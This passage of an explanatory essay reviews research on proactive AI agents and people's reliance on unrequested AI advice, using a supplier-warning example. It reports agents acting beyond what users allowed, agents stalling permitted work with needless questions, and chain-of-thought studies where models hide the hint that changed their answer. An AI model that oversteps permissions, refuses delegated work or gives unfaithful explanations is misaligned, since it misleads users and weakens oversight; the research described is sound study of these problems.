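Capability triples from the bottom row to the top, while depth match rises by only ten points. Across single runs, capability has a correlation of 0.31 with timing and 0.34 with depth match. Squaring these correlations shows that only 10 to 12 percent of the variation in either measure goes along with capability. So a firm that picks the most capable model can't assume it will also interrupt at the right time or stop where it should.

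The timing score is harsh, though, because staying silent about the less urgent task never counts as postponing it. Over all 23 combinations, agents took up the urgent task 44 percent of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11 percent of the time. An agent that brought up Jordan's purchase on Tuesday and didn't mention the warranty until Sunday would score 0, although Jordan would probably be happy with that. The score therefore partly measures whether agents announce their plans. It also depends a lot on the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 41 percent with one and 62 percent with another. Each scenario has one conflict, so all of these results are based on only ten conflicts.

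The agents' more common failing was doing too little, although the depth scores might suggest that they overstep half the time. When the user had delegated an action, agents ended without a valid attempt at it in 77 percent of cases. Claude Opus 5 did so in 46 percent.

Some tasks in Proactivity-Gym call for no action because the problem has gone away or somebody has already dealt with it. An agent gets credit for holding back if the records it read justify doing so. This is sensible, since an agent that never read them shouldn't get credit for saying nothing. But these cases go into the general capability score, and a firm can't tell from that score how often an agent would bother people needlessly.

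### What thirty people minded

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge written scenarios, most of them adapted from the simulation. The participants were 24 students and 6 working professionals, all regular users of language models.

Some questions were about timing. In one, the user is working on a job application with an AI service and needs 8 points of the day's usage allowance to finish. The agent offers to write up the user's work history for a later application, but doing it now would leave only 4 points. When correct help interfered with current work in this way, people accepted it 26.7 percent of the time. They accepted help prepared overnight 97.8 percent of the time, even when it contained mistakes that would take them about 20 minutes to fix.

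The comparison overstates the effect of timing, because the immediate help also used up something the user needed. (The study's appendix gives a slightly smaller gain, 67.7 points instead of 71.1, probably because the 97.8 percent comes from a separate question about imperfect work.) A better test of timing alone is the case in which immediate help threatened no deadline, took no resources and needed only ten minutes of review. People still preferred the overnight version 64.4 percent of the time, though one participant wanted the agent to work during the day so that it could be corrected midway.

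In the test of trust, people read four week-long logs of an agent at work and gave ratings after days 2, 4 and 7. The agent's work was always correct, and only the depth of its interventions varied. In one log, the user of a language-class app says, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session to a free evening slot and tells the user afterwards.

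Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent got the depth wrong after respecting the user's wishes, and rose by 1.27 when an agent got it right after getting it wrong. When an agent got it right, then wrong, then right again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although people rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant saw no great harm in the mistake but wrote that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

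The agent had only one later occasion to rebuild trust by behaving well, and participants read about the whole week in one sitting. It is unknown whether a real manager's trust would still be a point lower after two months of good behaviour.

People valued correct work more than being asked for permission, choosing it over faulty work in 92 percent of comparisons. When the user had asked to approve things first, 68 percent preferred slightly incomplete work from an agent that asked over complete work from one that didn't. When the user had delegated the job, only 15 percent preferred slightly incomplete work from an agent that went ahead over complete work from one that asked. So people forgave an agent for asking too much far more readily than for asking too little. Repeated needless questions still reduced trust somewhat. One participant explained, "I stopped trusting it after it asked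 the user again twice".

### Why the AI judges missed it

The AI judges in Proactivity-Gym gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, although it got the depth wrong in almost half of its tasks, going too far or not far enough. The judges' trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with capability but only 0.23 with depth match. Oh and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly reward good work and are too tolerant of agents that get the depth wrong.

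The judges' instructions probably contribute to this. They define each of the five aspects of trust in a sentence, and none of the definitions includes keeping to what the user allowed. One aspect, technical competence, is nearly the same as task capability. A judge that follows the definitions closely, and isn't affected by the change as the user would be, can give high marks to a flawless calendar entry that the user didn't authorise.

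But the people and the judges rated different things. People read only logs of correct work, so only depth could affect their ratings. The judges read runs that ranged from excellent to useless, and anyone grading that mixture would give quality a lot of weight. The agents' mistakes about depth were also mostly failures to act, which people tended to forgive when the work was good. Some of the judges' tolerance may therefore be reasonable. Giving the judges the same four logs that people read would show how much of the gap is real.

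The two judge models in Proactivity-Gym, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemini, ranked the 23 combinations in nearly the same order, but both could miss the same errors. Their scores also differed. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini gave the agents' work an average of 60 for correctness and grounding, while Qwen gave it 43. The score of 65.1 for Claude Opus 5 is therefore good evidence that it did better than the others, but weak evidence of how good its work was. A firm can ask its managers whether they trust a system, and it can count oversteps directly from the records.

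### Finding work in an office's records

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a test from Microsoft, simulates six months in a company, with mail, chats, calendars, documents and business software. An agent looks through one employee's workspace on a given day, lists the jobs the employee still has to do, and then carries them out. The test uses no AI judges. A job counts as found if the agent cites the message that created it, and a program grades the work by comparing the company's records before and after. The test has 120 jobs, and 17 models each went through them three times.

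| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms per run | Finished requests treated as open | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 12 | 19% | 69.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.1% | 97.5% | 53 | 49% | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7% | 97.0% | 7 | 9% | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.5% | 94.1% | 74 | 88% | 63.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 98.9% | 13 | 13% | 54.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 50.3% | 127 | 100% | 23.4 |

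Across all runs, the agents raised 1,663 false alarms. In 60 percent of these they reopened a request that somebody had already answered, in 28 percent they took on a colleague's job, and in 13 percent they treated background material as a task. They very rarely invented evidence; 99.6 percent of the records they cited existed. The pump maker's system could also reopen a settled matter if it found an old complaint about Corvane and missed the reply that resolved it.

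The best precision here isn't comparable to the 15 percent of a scan for rare supplier problems, though it is far higher. In this test, a colleague has already asked the employee for each job, or something in the company has created it, and the agent only has to notice it. Each of the 94 workspaces contains at least one job, so the right list is never empty. The closest thing to a measure of restraint is how agents handled finished requests. Of the 2,304 they brought up, they correctly marked 57 percent as done and treated the rest as open.

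The overall score also doesn't count the harm a false alarm could do. Chen and colleagues had agents carry out only the listed jobs that matched a real one, so Grok 4.7 could raise 74 false alarms per run and still come fourth. In a real company, it might have sent a client the same report twice. Precision correlated only weakly with the quality of the work (0.27), and the correlation became negative (−0.30) without the three models that were worst at finding jobs. With so few models, this mostly means that a firm has to measure the two separately.

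Asking for confirmation counts against an agent here, because the simulated employee has authorised every change in advance. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly every job but ranked seventh, because it stopped to ask, or reported that it was blocked, in 41 percent of those it attempted. GPT-6 Luna found two requests about unpaid invoices from the same person on the same day. One was to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, and the other was to send those past their due date. The agent mistook these separate jobs for conflicting rules, asked which applied and sent nothing, so it scored zero on both. A finance manager might still prefer that question to a wrong batch of invoices, as the Reviewer in Proactivity-Gym would.

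### Finding a problem that nobody has reported

The Corvane message resembles the puzzles for language models in *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) more than it resembles an overlooked email. Each of the paper's 1,000 cases gives the model about 80 invented emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to one professional. These contain a problem that is holding up the person's work, often with the evidence spread over several documents. The model has to find the relevant documents, name the problem and choose the one correct remedy from about 25 possible actions. If a client document is missing, for example, the right action might be to remind the employee responsible, while escalating to management would be wrong.

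The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40 percent on choosing the remedy. GPT-5 found 59 percent of the relevant documents and Claude Opus 4.1 found 41 percent, but they were about equally good at naming the problem. GPT-4.1-mini named it almost as well as either but scored only half as high on the remedy, so naming a problem correctly did not guarantee choosing the right remedy. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher, but this pattern may persist.

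Three people with mathematics or computing degrees each tried shortened versions of 25 cases, with the irrelevant documents removed. On average, they named the problem correctly in 71 percent of cases and the remedy in 67 percent, but one of them named the problem in only 46 percent, so the single right answer isn't always obvious even to a careful reader.

This test does not simulate the passage of time or include a user, and every case contains a problem. A system that would raise false alarms every day would therefore not lose points for it. The scores measure how well a model finds a problem when one is known to exist, without accounting for how often problems occur.

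### Interrupting at a bad moment

Nathani and colleagues measure how often an agent speaks up and how simulated users react. Their test has 143 scenarios on a simulated phone with apps for messages, email, shopping and so on. A language model plays the user and has to open apps and move through screens as a person would. The agent watches, may propose something, and acts only if the user accepts.

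Claude 4.5 Sonnet made a proposal on 12.8 percent of its turns, and the user accepted 78.2 percent of them. GPT-5 made proposals on 28.1 percent of turns, with 70.2 percent accepted. Some proposals came too early, such as a meeting about an email when the user had seen only its first line. The user then looked for more information before deciding, which happened with 18 percent of Claude's proposals, 23 percent of GPT-5's and 75 percent of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. When Nathani and colleagues added up to six irrelevant notifications a minute, the models did not make more proposals, which is some evidence of restraint.

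A high acceptance rate did not mean that the agent completed the task. Claude's average success rate was 42 percent, about the highest of the seven models. In four attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 61 percent of scenarios but all four times in only 18 percent. In the other 43 percent, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so whether the user got useful help varied between attempts.

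The simulated users are the weakest part of this kind of test. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't get tired, multitask or differ in how trusting they are. *π-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks in which assistants must fill in the gaps in vague requests, also relies on simulated users because long tests with real ones are expensive and hard to reproduce.

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, show one way in which the imitation fails. They recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and looked at the gaps between the moments when people turned to an AI tool. They measured how unevenly these moments were spread with

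burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap and σ is its standard deviation. Real people scored 0.787, which means that the standard deviation was about 8.4 times the average gap: they asked several things in quick succession and then nothing for a long time. A language model that decided at the same points in time whether to ask for help scored 0.166, with a standard deviation only 1.4 times the average. An agent that learns when to interrupt from such a simulated user will expect a much steadier rhythm than any office has.

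*ProAgentBench* avoids that problem by using real records of when people went looking for help, which are a good guide to when help would be welcome. Precision then reflects how often the agent makes false interruptions, and recall measures how many of the needs it caught. But if an agent warned a manager about a foundry she had seen no reason to worry about, the warning would count as a false interruption even if it was correct, because she wasn't looking for help.

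### Small stakes and known answers

Most of the mistakes that an agent can make in these tests do little harm, such as buying the wrong cable, bothering somebody about a finished report or adding a language lesson to the calendar without asking. Nathani and colleagues suggest adding a banking app, where a wrong intervention would do much more harm and agents would need to be surer before proposing anything. Without such cases, the scores don't measure whether an agent becomes more careful as the stakes rise.

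Simulations also work because their designers know the answers. Chen and colleagues can compute which invoices the agent should have sent, and Pasternak and colleagues decided in advance which remedy was right. To test the advice to move 40 percent of orders away from Corvane, somebody would have to decide what happens to both foundries over the next year under each choice. The test would then measure how well the advice matched that person's view of the casting business.

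## Experiments on people who receive advice they did not request

A false warning about Corvane does little harm if the purchasing manager recognises that it is false, or at least that she can't tell whether it is true. Simulated users can't show how often real people do this, so researchers take advice whose quality they already know, give it to volunteers and count how often the volunteers follow it.

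Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also received advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong. Excessive deference is easier to detect when the adviser is bad, because following a good adviser is sensible.

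In the first two experiments, some people could press a button to see the AI's answer. They withheld 6 percent of their own answers in one experiment and 3 percent in the other, compared with 36 and 44 percent among people without the button.

In Study 4, the last experiment, the advice appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it. Half of the 853 participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. The last column below is 100 minus the other two.

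| | Withheld | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice shown, no money | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Without money at stake, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. Withheld answers fell by 34 points and right answers by 20, so the AI filled gaps in people's knowledge with wrong answers and also led people away from answers they would have got right. With money at stake, the payment rule implies an average loss over the six questions of about 39 cents for people who saw the advice and about 4 cents for those who didn't.

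People with the AI were also much more confident. Marcoccia and colleagues measured this only in Study 2, where 812 people had to press the button to see the advice. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although the share of right answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. With money at stake, confidence averaged 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it. Some of this gap probably comes from people who withheld an answer and reported low confidence. But the group with neither AI nor money withheld only 17 percent of answers, and even if confidence was zero for all of those, it would average only about 36 for the rest.

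Study 3 was the same as Study 4 except that participants had to press a button to see the AI's advice. When no money was at stake, the AI reduced withheld answers from 32 to 2 percent in Study 3 and from 35 to 1 percent in Study 4. These results are close, but they come from separate experiments with different participants. People in Study 3 also pressed the button on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, so they usually saw the advice anyway. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about managers who would rarely ask for advice.

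Study 4 also differs from the Corvane message because its participants already had a question to answer. The manager who receives the Corvane message gets the question and the answer together, and first has to decide whether the question is worth her time.

She also knows her suppliers better than most people know the turtle in *Momo*, so she might resist bad advice more. Marcoccia and colleagues think the effect comes from having a fluent answer available, so they see no reason why it should be specific to films. But they haven't tested other subjects or an AI that is usually right.

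These experiments also can't show the benefit of good advice, which wouldn't have to be very accurate to help here. With money at stake, a person who always followed an AI that was right about 47 percent of the time would have done no worse than the average person without AI. But advice can be mostly wrong outside a laboratory too. The scan for rare supplier problems described earlier was right only 15 percent of the time.

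### What people see first

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgements towards the first number or opinion they see. Researchers can measure it by randomly showing people different starting points. Suppose some purchasing managers read a recommendation to move 20 percent of the orders, others read one to move 60 percent, and all of them then study the same file. If the first group moves 30 percent on average and the second moves 50 percent, the anchoring index is the 20-point gap in their decisions divided by the 40-point gap in the advice, or 0.5. The index would be 0 if the starting point made no difference and 1 if people copied it.

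If a person has already given an answer, researchers can measure how far the advice moves it:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A manager who planned to move 10 percent, read a recommendation of 40 percent and settled on 20 percent gave the advice a weight of 10 / 30, or one third. According to earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people usually give other people's advice about this much weight, though giving it more would make them more accurate. But a manager who had no view about Corvane before Monday's message has no first answer to put into the formula.

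In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the AI summaries that Amazon shows alongside customer reviews affect people differently when read before the reviews rather than after. They asked 278 people to consider buying a friend four products, including a camera and a dog leash. People rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, then again after the AI summary and after four customer reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews and half after. The researchers edited real summaries so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features.

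In their regression, a negative summary lowered a typical rating by about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews but only 0.6 points when it came after them. A positive summary raised the rating by 0.3 points when it came before the reviews and 0.2 points when it came after. Ratings may have had little room to rise because the seller's description had already left them high. The result still matters for unprompted advice because much of that advice consists of warnings.

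Part of the effect of order may be sensible, because someone who has just read the reviews has good reason to give a summary of them less weight. There was also no right answer about the products, so the experiment doesn't show which order led to better judgements.

The reviews influenced people about equally whether they read them before or after the summary, and when the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. So the foreman at the loading dock could probably still change the manager's mind if she spoke to him after reading the system's message.

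Asking people afterwards what had influenced them would be less useful than measuring how far their ratings moved. Wang and colleagues had people rank the sources by how helpful they were. In about 28 percent of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 percent of cases.

### When several AI advisers agree

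A firm's separate agents for purchasing, finance and production might all recommend moving orders away from Corvane. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this kind of agreement in an experiment with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. People gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70 percent of cases, and a language model wrote the reasons for its advice. People's first answers were right 64 percent of the time.

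People with three advisers reacted very differently to a unanimous panel than to a split one. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with the panel's majority.

| Prediction | Kept a right answer, panel split | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Switched to the right answer, panel split | Switched to the right answer, panel unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% | 46% | 90% |
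| Reoffending | 75% | 42% | 31% | 54% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% | 37% | 59% |

People were more likely to follow advisers who agreed with one another, whether the advice was right or wrong. This helps if unanimous panels are usually right, which depends on whether the advisers make separate mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, a unanimous panel is right 93 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 percent when they always make the same mistakes. The pump maker's agents would all read the same misleading delivery dates and might well run on the same language model, so their agreement would add very little to one agent's warning.

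Some people went with whatever most of the advisers recommended. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". In one version, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not measurably change how often people followed them.

Having three advisers instead of one raised accuracy from 70.6 to 73.7 percent for predictions about income and from 64 to 68 percent for dating, with no clear change for reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any of these tasks. With five advisers, a single dissenter often made people hesitate. In the reoffending task, people switched their answer 67 percent of the time when all five advisers disagreed with them, but 38 percent of the time when only four did. When the advisers split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

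A firm could therefore do harm by showing the manager only the majority view of its agents. Showing her every close split among them doesn't seem to help either.

### An adviser that keeps being wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser with practice. Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then each discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was right in all, half or none of the first four rounds. In the fifth round it always disagreed with the student.

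In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after every round. The fifth round used a question they were unsure about. In that round, 95 percent switched to the model's answer if the model had been right in all four earlier rounds, 80 percent if it had been right in two and 61 percent if it had been wrong in all four.

The second experiment was the same except that students never learned the correct answers. The three figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent. Students who had talked to the always-wrong model rated it as mistaken somewhat more often than students who had talked to the always-right one, but they followed it just as much.

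The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked to the model, and others saw only a one-line hint that stated which answer was correct. The table shows how many gave up their right answer.

| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
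|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students did not learn the answers | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, students learned the answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, students did not learn the answers | 19% | 16% |

The hint is closer to an unprompted recommendation because students saw it without asking, whereas they had to open each conversation themselves. But the hint also came without reasons, so the experiment can't show which difference made it weaker. A message like the one about Corvane is unrequested, like the hint, but it includes an argument.

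People could detect some bad advice by themselves. In the first round of the first two experiments, where students felt sure about the questions, the model persuaded 84 percent of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. A manager who knows Corvane well may have a similar advantage. But the students' advantage disappeared on questions they were unsure about, and a proactive system is most useful for things the manager doesn't already know.

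She also rarely gets the quick corrections that helped the students. She may not learn whether the warning was right for months if she leaves the orders with Corvane, or ever if she moves them. The rows without answers are therefore the better guide for most supplier warnings, at least until somebody in the firm checks old warnings and tells her the results.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion.

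The students who stopped following GPT-4.5 after four wrong answers were right to distrust it, so they were not showing algorithm aversion. They also lost faith slowly in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the always-wrong model persuaded 56 percent of the students it disagreed with in the first round and 35 percent in the fourth. One possible reason this differs from Dietvorst's result is that people who choose a forecaster in advance have only its record to go on, whereas the students heard a new argument each time.

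In one experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba found that people both rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice. With one adviser, people predicting reoffending switched to a correct recommendation only 36 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people predicting income. "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility," said one person who was predicting reoffending. In the dating task, the typical person with one adviser was right 64 percent of the time, but would have been right 70 percent of the time by copying the adviser. When people in that task had the right answer and the adviser was wrong, they switched to the adviser's answer 44 percent of the time.

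Judging from these experiments, people seem most likely to follow bad advice when they are unsure, the advice is argued persuasively and nobody tells them how it turned out. They are more likely to reject good advice when they have seen the adviser's mistakes or feel that a machine shouldn't decide the matter. A proactive system can create both sets of conditions at different times. A new manager who has never seen one of its warnings fail may believe the Corvane message too readily, while a colleague who has investigated a dozen false alarms may delete it unread.

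The second problem is worst for systems that are worth having despite many false alarms, such as the earlier scan when a true flag saved 20 hours. If its flags come in random order, there is a 43 percent chance that a manager's first five are all false. Many managers would give up on the system by then, even though it is worth keeping. Telling them beforehand that about six in seven flags will be false might help, because false alarms would surprise them less, but these experiments didn't test that.

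### What might help

Attempts to improve reliance on AI have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They found that interventions improved it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

One remedy is for the manager to write down what she would do before she sees the recommendation. In the study by Tsuchiya and Baba, everyone answered before seeing any advice. When a single adviser then gave wrong advice, people kept a right answer in 49 percent of cases for income, 73 percent for reoffending and 56 percent for dating. In the film study, where the unrequested advice came before people answered, the share of right answers fell from 27 to 7 percent, about a quarter of the usual level. The comparison suggests that judging first helps, but the evidence is weak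 because the tasks were different and the film adviser was almost always wrong. A better test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice.

Judging before seeing the advice is not enough by itself. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, all the students had committed to an answer with great confidence. When they didn't learn the correct answers, between 38 and 48 percent of those who talked to the model abandoned their answer.

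Judging before seeing the advice might also make people stick to their first answer when the advice is right. The participants who switched to correct advice only 36 percent of the time had all judged first. There was no comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much of their reluctance to switch came from having already committed to an answer.

The participants made 50 predictions in a session of about 50 minutes, which also included instructions and a questionnaire. Each case involved a first answer, one or more pieces of advice and a final answer, and took less than a minute on average. Supplier decisions would take longer. At five minutes each, writing down a view on all 585 flags from the scan would take about 49 hours, compared with about 5 hours for the 64 flags that remained under stricter control of false discoveries. A firm could save time by requiring a written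 view only for recommendations that would be expensive to get wrong.

Another difficulty with unprompted advice is that the manager can't judge the Corvane question before the system raises it. The system could get around this by sending the message in two steps. It would first show her the late delivery entries and the payment request and ask what she makes of them, then reveal the 40 percent only after she replied, so that she would be less likely to anchor on it. But the system would still have chosen the question and left out the warehouse's memo, so her view could be wrong for the same reason as the system's.

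There is especially little research on professionals. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, who have no expertise to protect. Twenty studies used a procedure with several steps, typically a first answer, then the AI's advice and then a final answer. Only four showed the advice from the start, and some did both. Most of this research therefore builds in the remedy of answering first instead of testing it.

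The experiment on Amazon's summaries is the closest test of delaying advice. The same summary influenced people much less when they saw it after reading the reviews, though the delay was only the time it took to read four reviews. Delaying a summary would presumably weaken the influence of a good one as well as a bad one, and the experiment can't show which effect matters more because there was no right answer about the products.

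For Corvane, the system could ask the manager to call the warehouse on Monday and hold its recommendation until Tuesday. That would use one of the three days before the order goes out on Thursday. The experiment gives no reason to think that waiting a day would work without giving her anything new to look at.

**Rewarding accuracy.** Money helped somewhat in the film experiments. In Study 4, people who saw the AI's advice were right 14 percent of the time with money at stake and 7 percent without, and they withheld 7 percent of their answers instead of 1 percent. Even with money at stake, they were right only about half as often as people who had no AI. Reminders may matter too. In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment only once, and the payment had no clear effect on how many answers people withheld. In Study 3, they repeated the explanation beside every question, and people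 with access to the AI withheld 8 percent of their answers instead of 2 percent.

The researchers don't report how much longer people took, and they can't say whether the money would have made people ignore good advice. In Study 3, people with money at stake requested the AI's answer 14 percent less often, which was wise with this unreliable AI but would have been a mistake with a reliable one.

To get a similar effect, a firm would have to make it safe for a manager to say that she doesn't know. Rewarding her for how many alerts she acts on discourages her from admitting it.

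**Letting people decide when the system speaks.** In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) first had a researcher pose as an AI assistant while 14 people explored a public database of fatal police incidents in the United States. The researcher sent 70 unrequested messages, and people used 38 of them. The team then built a real assistant, SpotMe, for a second study with 16 people. Users can let SpotMe watch their screen and listen to them, and separately choose whether it stays silent, asks before helping or helps directly. They can also review some of the occasions when it considered speaking but didn't, with its reasons.

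Some participants let SpotMe watch everything but allowed it only to ask or stay silent. This could suit the purchasing manager, who could let the system monitor her records without interrupting her while she works on a budget. If she silenced it, she would miss its good advice along with the bad unless she read the withheld messages, which would take some of the time she had saved. The studies were small and didn't measure whether control made anyone's decisions more accurate.

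Being able to decline advice also does little to help people who nearly always choose to see it. In Study 3 of the film experiments, where people didn't have to press the button, they were right 11 percent of the time without money at stake, compared with 7 percent in Study 4, where they had no choice.

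## Tests of the explanations that accompany advice

A manager who reads almost everything a system sends her has to judge most of it by the reasons that come with it. An unprompted recommendation may have to explain four things: why the subject is Corvane, why it came up on Monday, why she should move orders to Tarn, and why that is better than doing something else. If she had asked about Corvane herself, she would already know the first two, and the answer would only have to explain the last two.

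A full explanation of why the system singled out a supplier would include how many suppliers it had compared. Suppose it picked Corvane because Corvane's recorded delivery gap had grown more than any other supplier's. The largest increase among 300 suppliers is weaker evidence of a problem than the same increase at one supplier that somebody already suspected.

The timing of the advice needs its own explanation. The gap passed the firm's limit over the weekend, and the next order goes out on Thursday. But the gap passed the limit only because warehouse staff now log deliveries on the day they inspect them, so the timing is really due to a change in the pump maker's own warehouse.

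The advice itself is harder to explain. Late deliveries are a reason to do something about Corvane, but they don't explain the figure of 40 percent. In a design like Kumar's, where a language model writes the next steps after the scoring, the figure could reflect little more than how such advice usually reads in the model's training text.

The manager would also want to know why the system rejected alternatives such as moving 20 percent, calling Corvane or asking the warehouse how it logs deliveries. If the message contains only reasons for moving 40 percent, she can't tell whether the system compared that option with any other.

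These four things can have different causes. The payment request may have had no effect on the alert but still led the language model to write 40 percent instead of 20. An explanation can therefore be faithful about the advice but not about the timing, so a firm has to test each separately.

### Changing an input to test a reason

Usually nobody knows what produced a recommendation, so researchers can't check its explanation directly. Instead, they change one thing in the input and run the system again.

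The pump maker could copy its records, replace the inspection dates with the dates the trucks arrived, and rerun the system. It could then restore the inspection dates, delete the payment request, and run the system again. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, it should run each version perhaps 30 times. Suppose the system recommends moving orders in 27 of 30 runs on the original records, in 2 of 30 with the corrected dates, and in 26 of 30 without the payment request. The advice then depends mostly on the dates and hardly at all on the payment request. A message that gives the payment request as the reason and leaves out the dates is unfaithful.

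The firm should also change a detail that shouldn't affect the advice, such as the supplier's name. If the advice changes, something is wrong with it, and the explanation almost certainly won't mention the name.

If the late dates and the payment request would each have triggered the advice alone, deleting either one leaves the advice unchanged, so both look irrelevant. The firm therefore also has to delete them together.

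Most published tests plant a hint in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. In a 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

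*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this to 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. An AI judge then read the chain of thought and decided whether it presented the answer as depending on the hint. The chain of thought did so in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent depending on the model. Larger models weren't clearly better at this.

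The type of hint mattered a lot. The last column below suggests what each might look like at the pump maker.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | An old warning about Corvane in the system's memory |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | An email from a director who dislikes Corvane |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | A "high risk" label in the supplier file |
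| The answer that the grading software expects | 77.7% | A target for how many warnings managers accept |
| An answer taken from a database without permission | 79.4% | A leaked letter from Corvane's bank |

A proactive system that remembers its past messages would often encounter the hint in the top row. If it warned about Corvane in the summer, that warning may be part of why it warns again in the autumn, even though the new message mentions only deliveries. The manager would then mistake the repeated suspicion for new evidence.

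The figures depend heavily on the method. When Young searched for keywords first and used AI judges only for unclear cases, the overall rate was 82.6 percent, and the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3 percent instead of 53.9. This is probably because a model can mention the professor without presenting the opinion as its reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, compared with 39 percent in the 2025 test, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Each model also answered each question only once without a hint, so a few of the switches might have happened without the hint.

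The purchasing manager would normally see only the finished message, not the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but the instructions told them to select an answer, not to justify it, and a short answer has little room for reasons. A business message that is supposed to give reasons might disclose more. A firm that wants to test explanations should keep the chain of thought and compare it with the message. This comparison may become less useful, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

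Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The paper presents early evidence that the models leaned towards yes or no and then found reasons for that answer. A system might argue convincingly that Corvane is riskier than Tarn and, on another day, that Tarn is riskier than Corvane.

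*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96 percent as similar as the reasoning in pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed by a statistically significant amount along with its answer. One decisive word, such as "not", may barely affect a similarity score, but a manager skimming two messages could miss it too.

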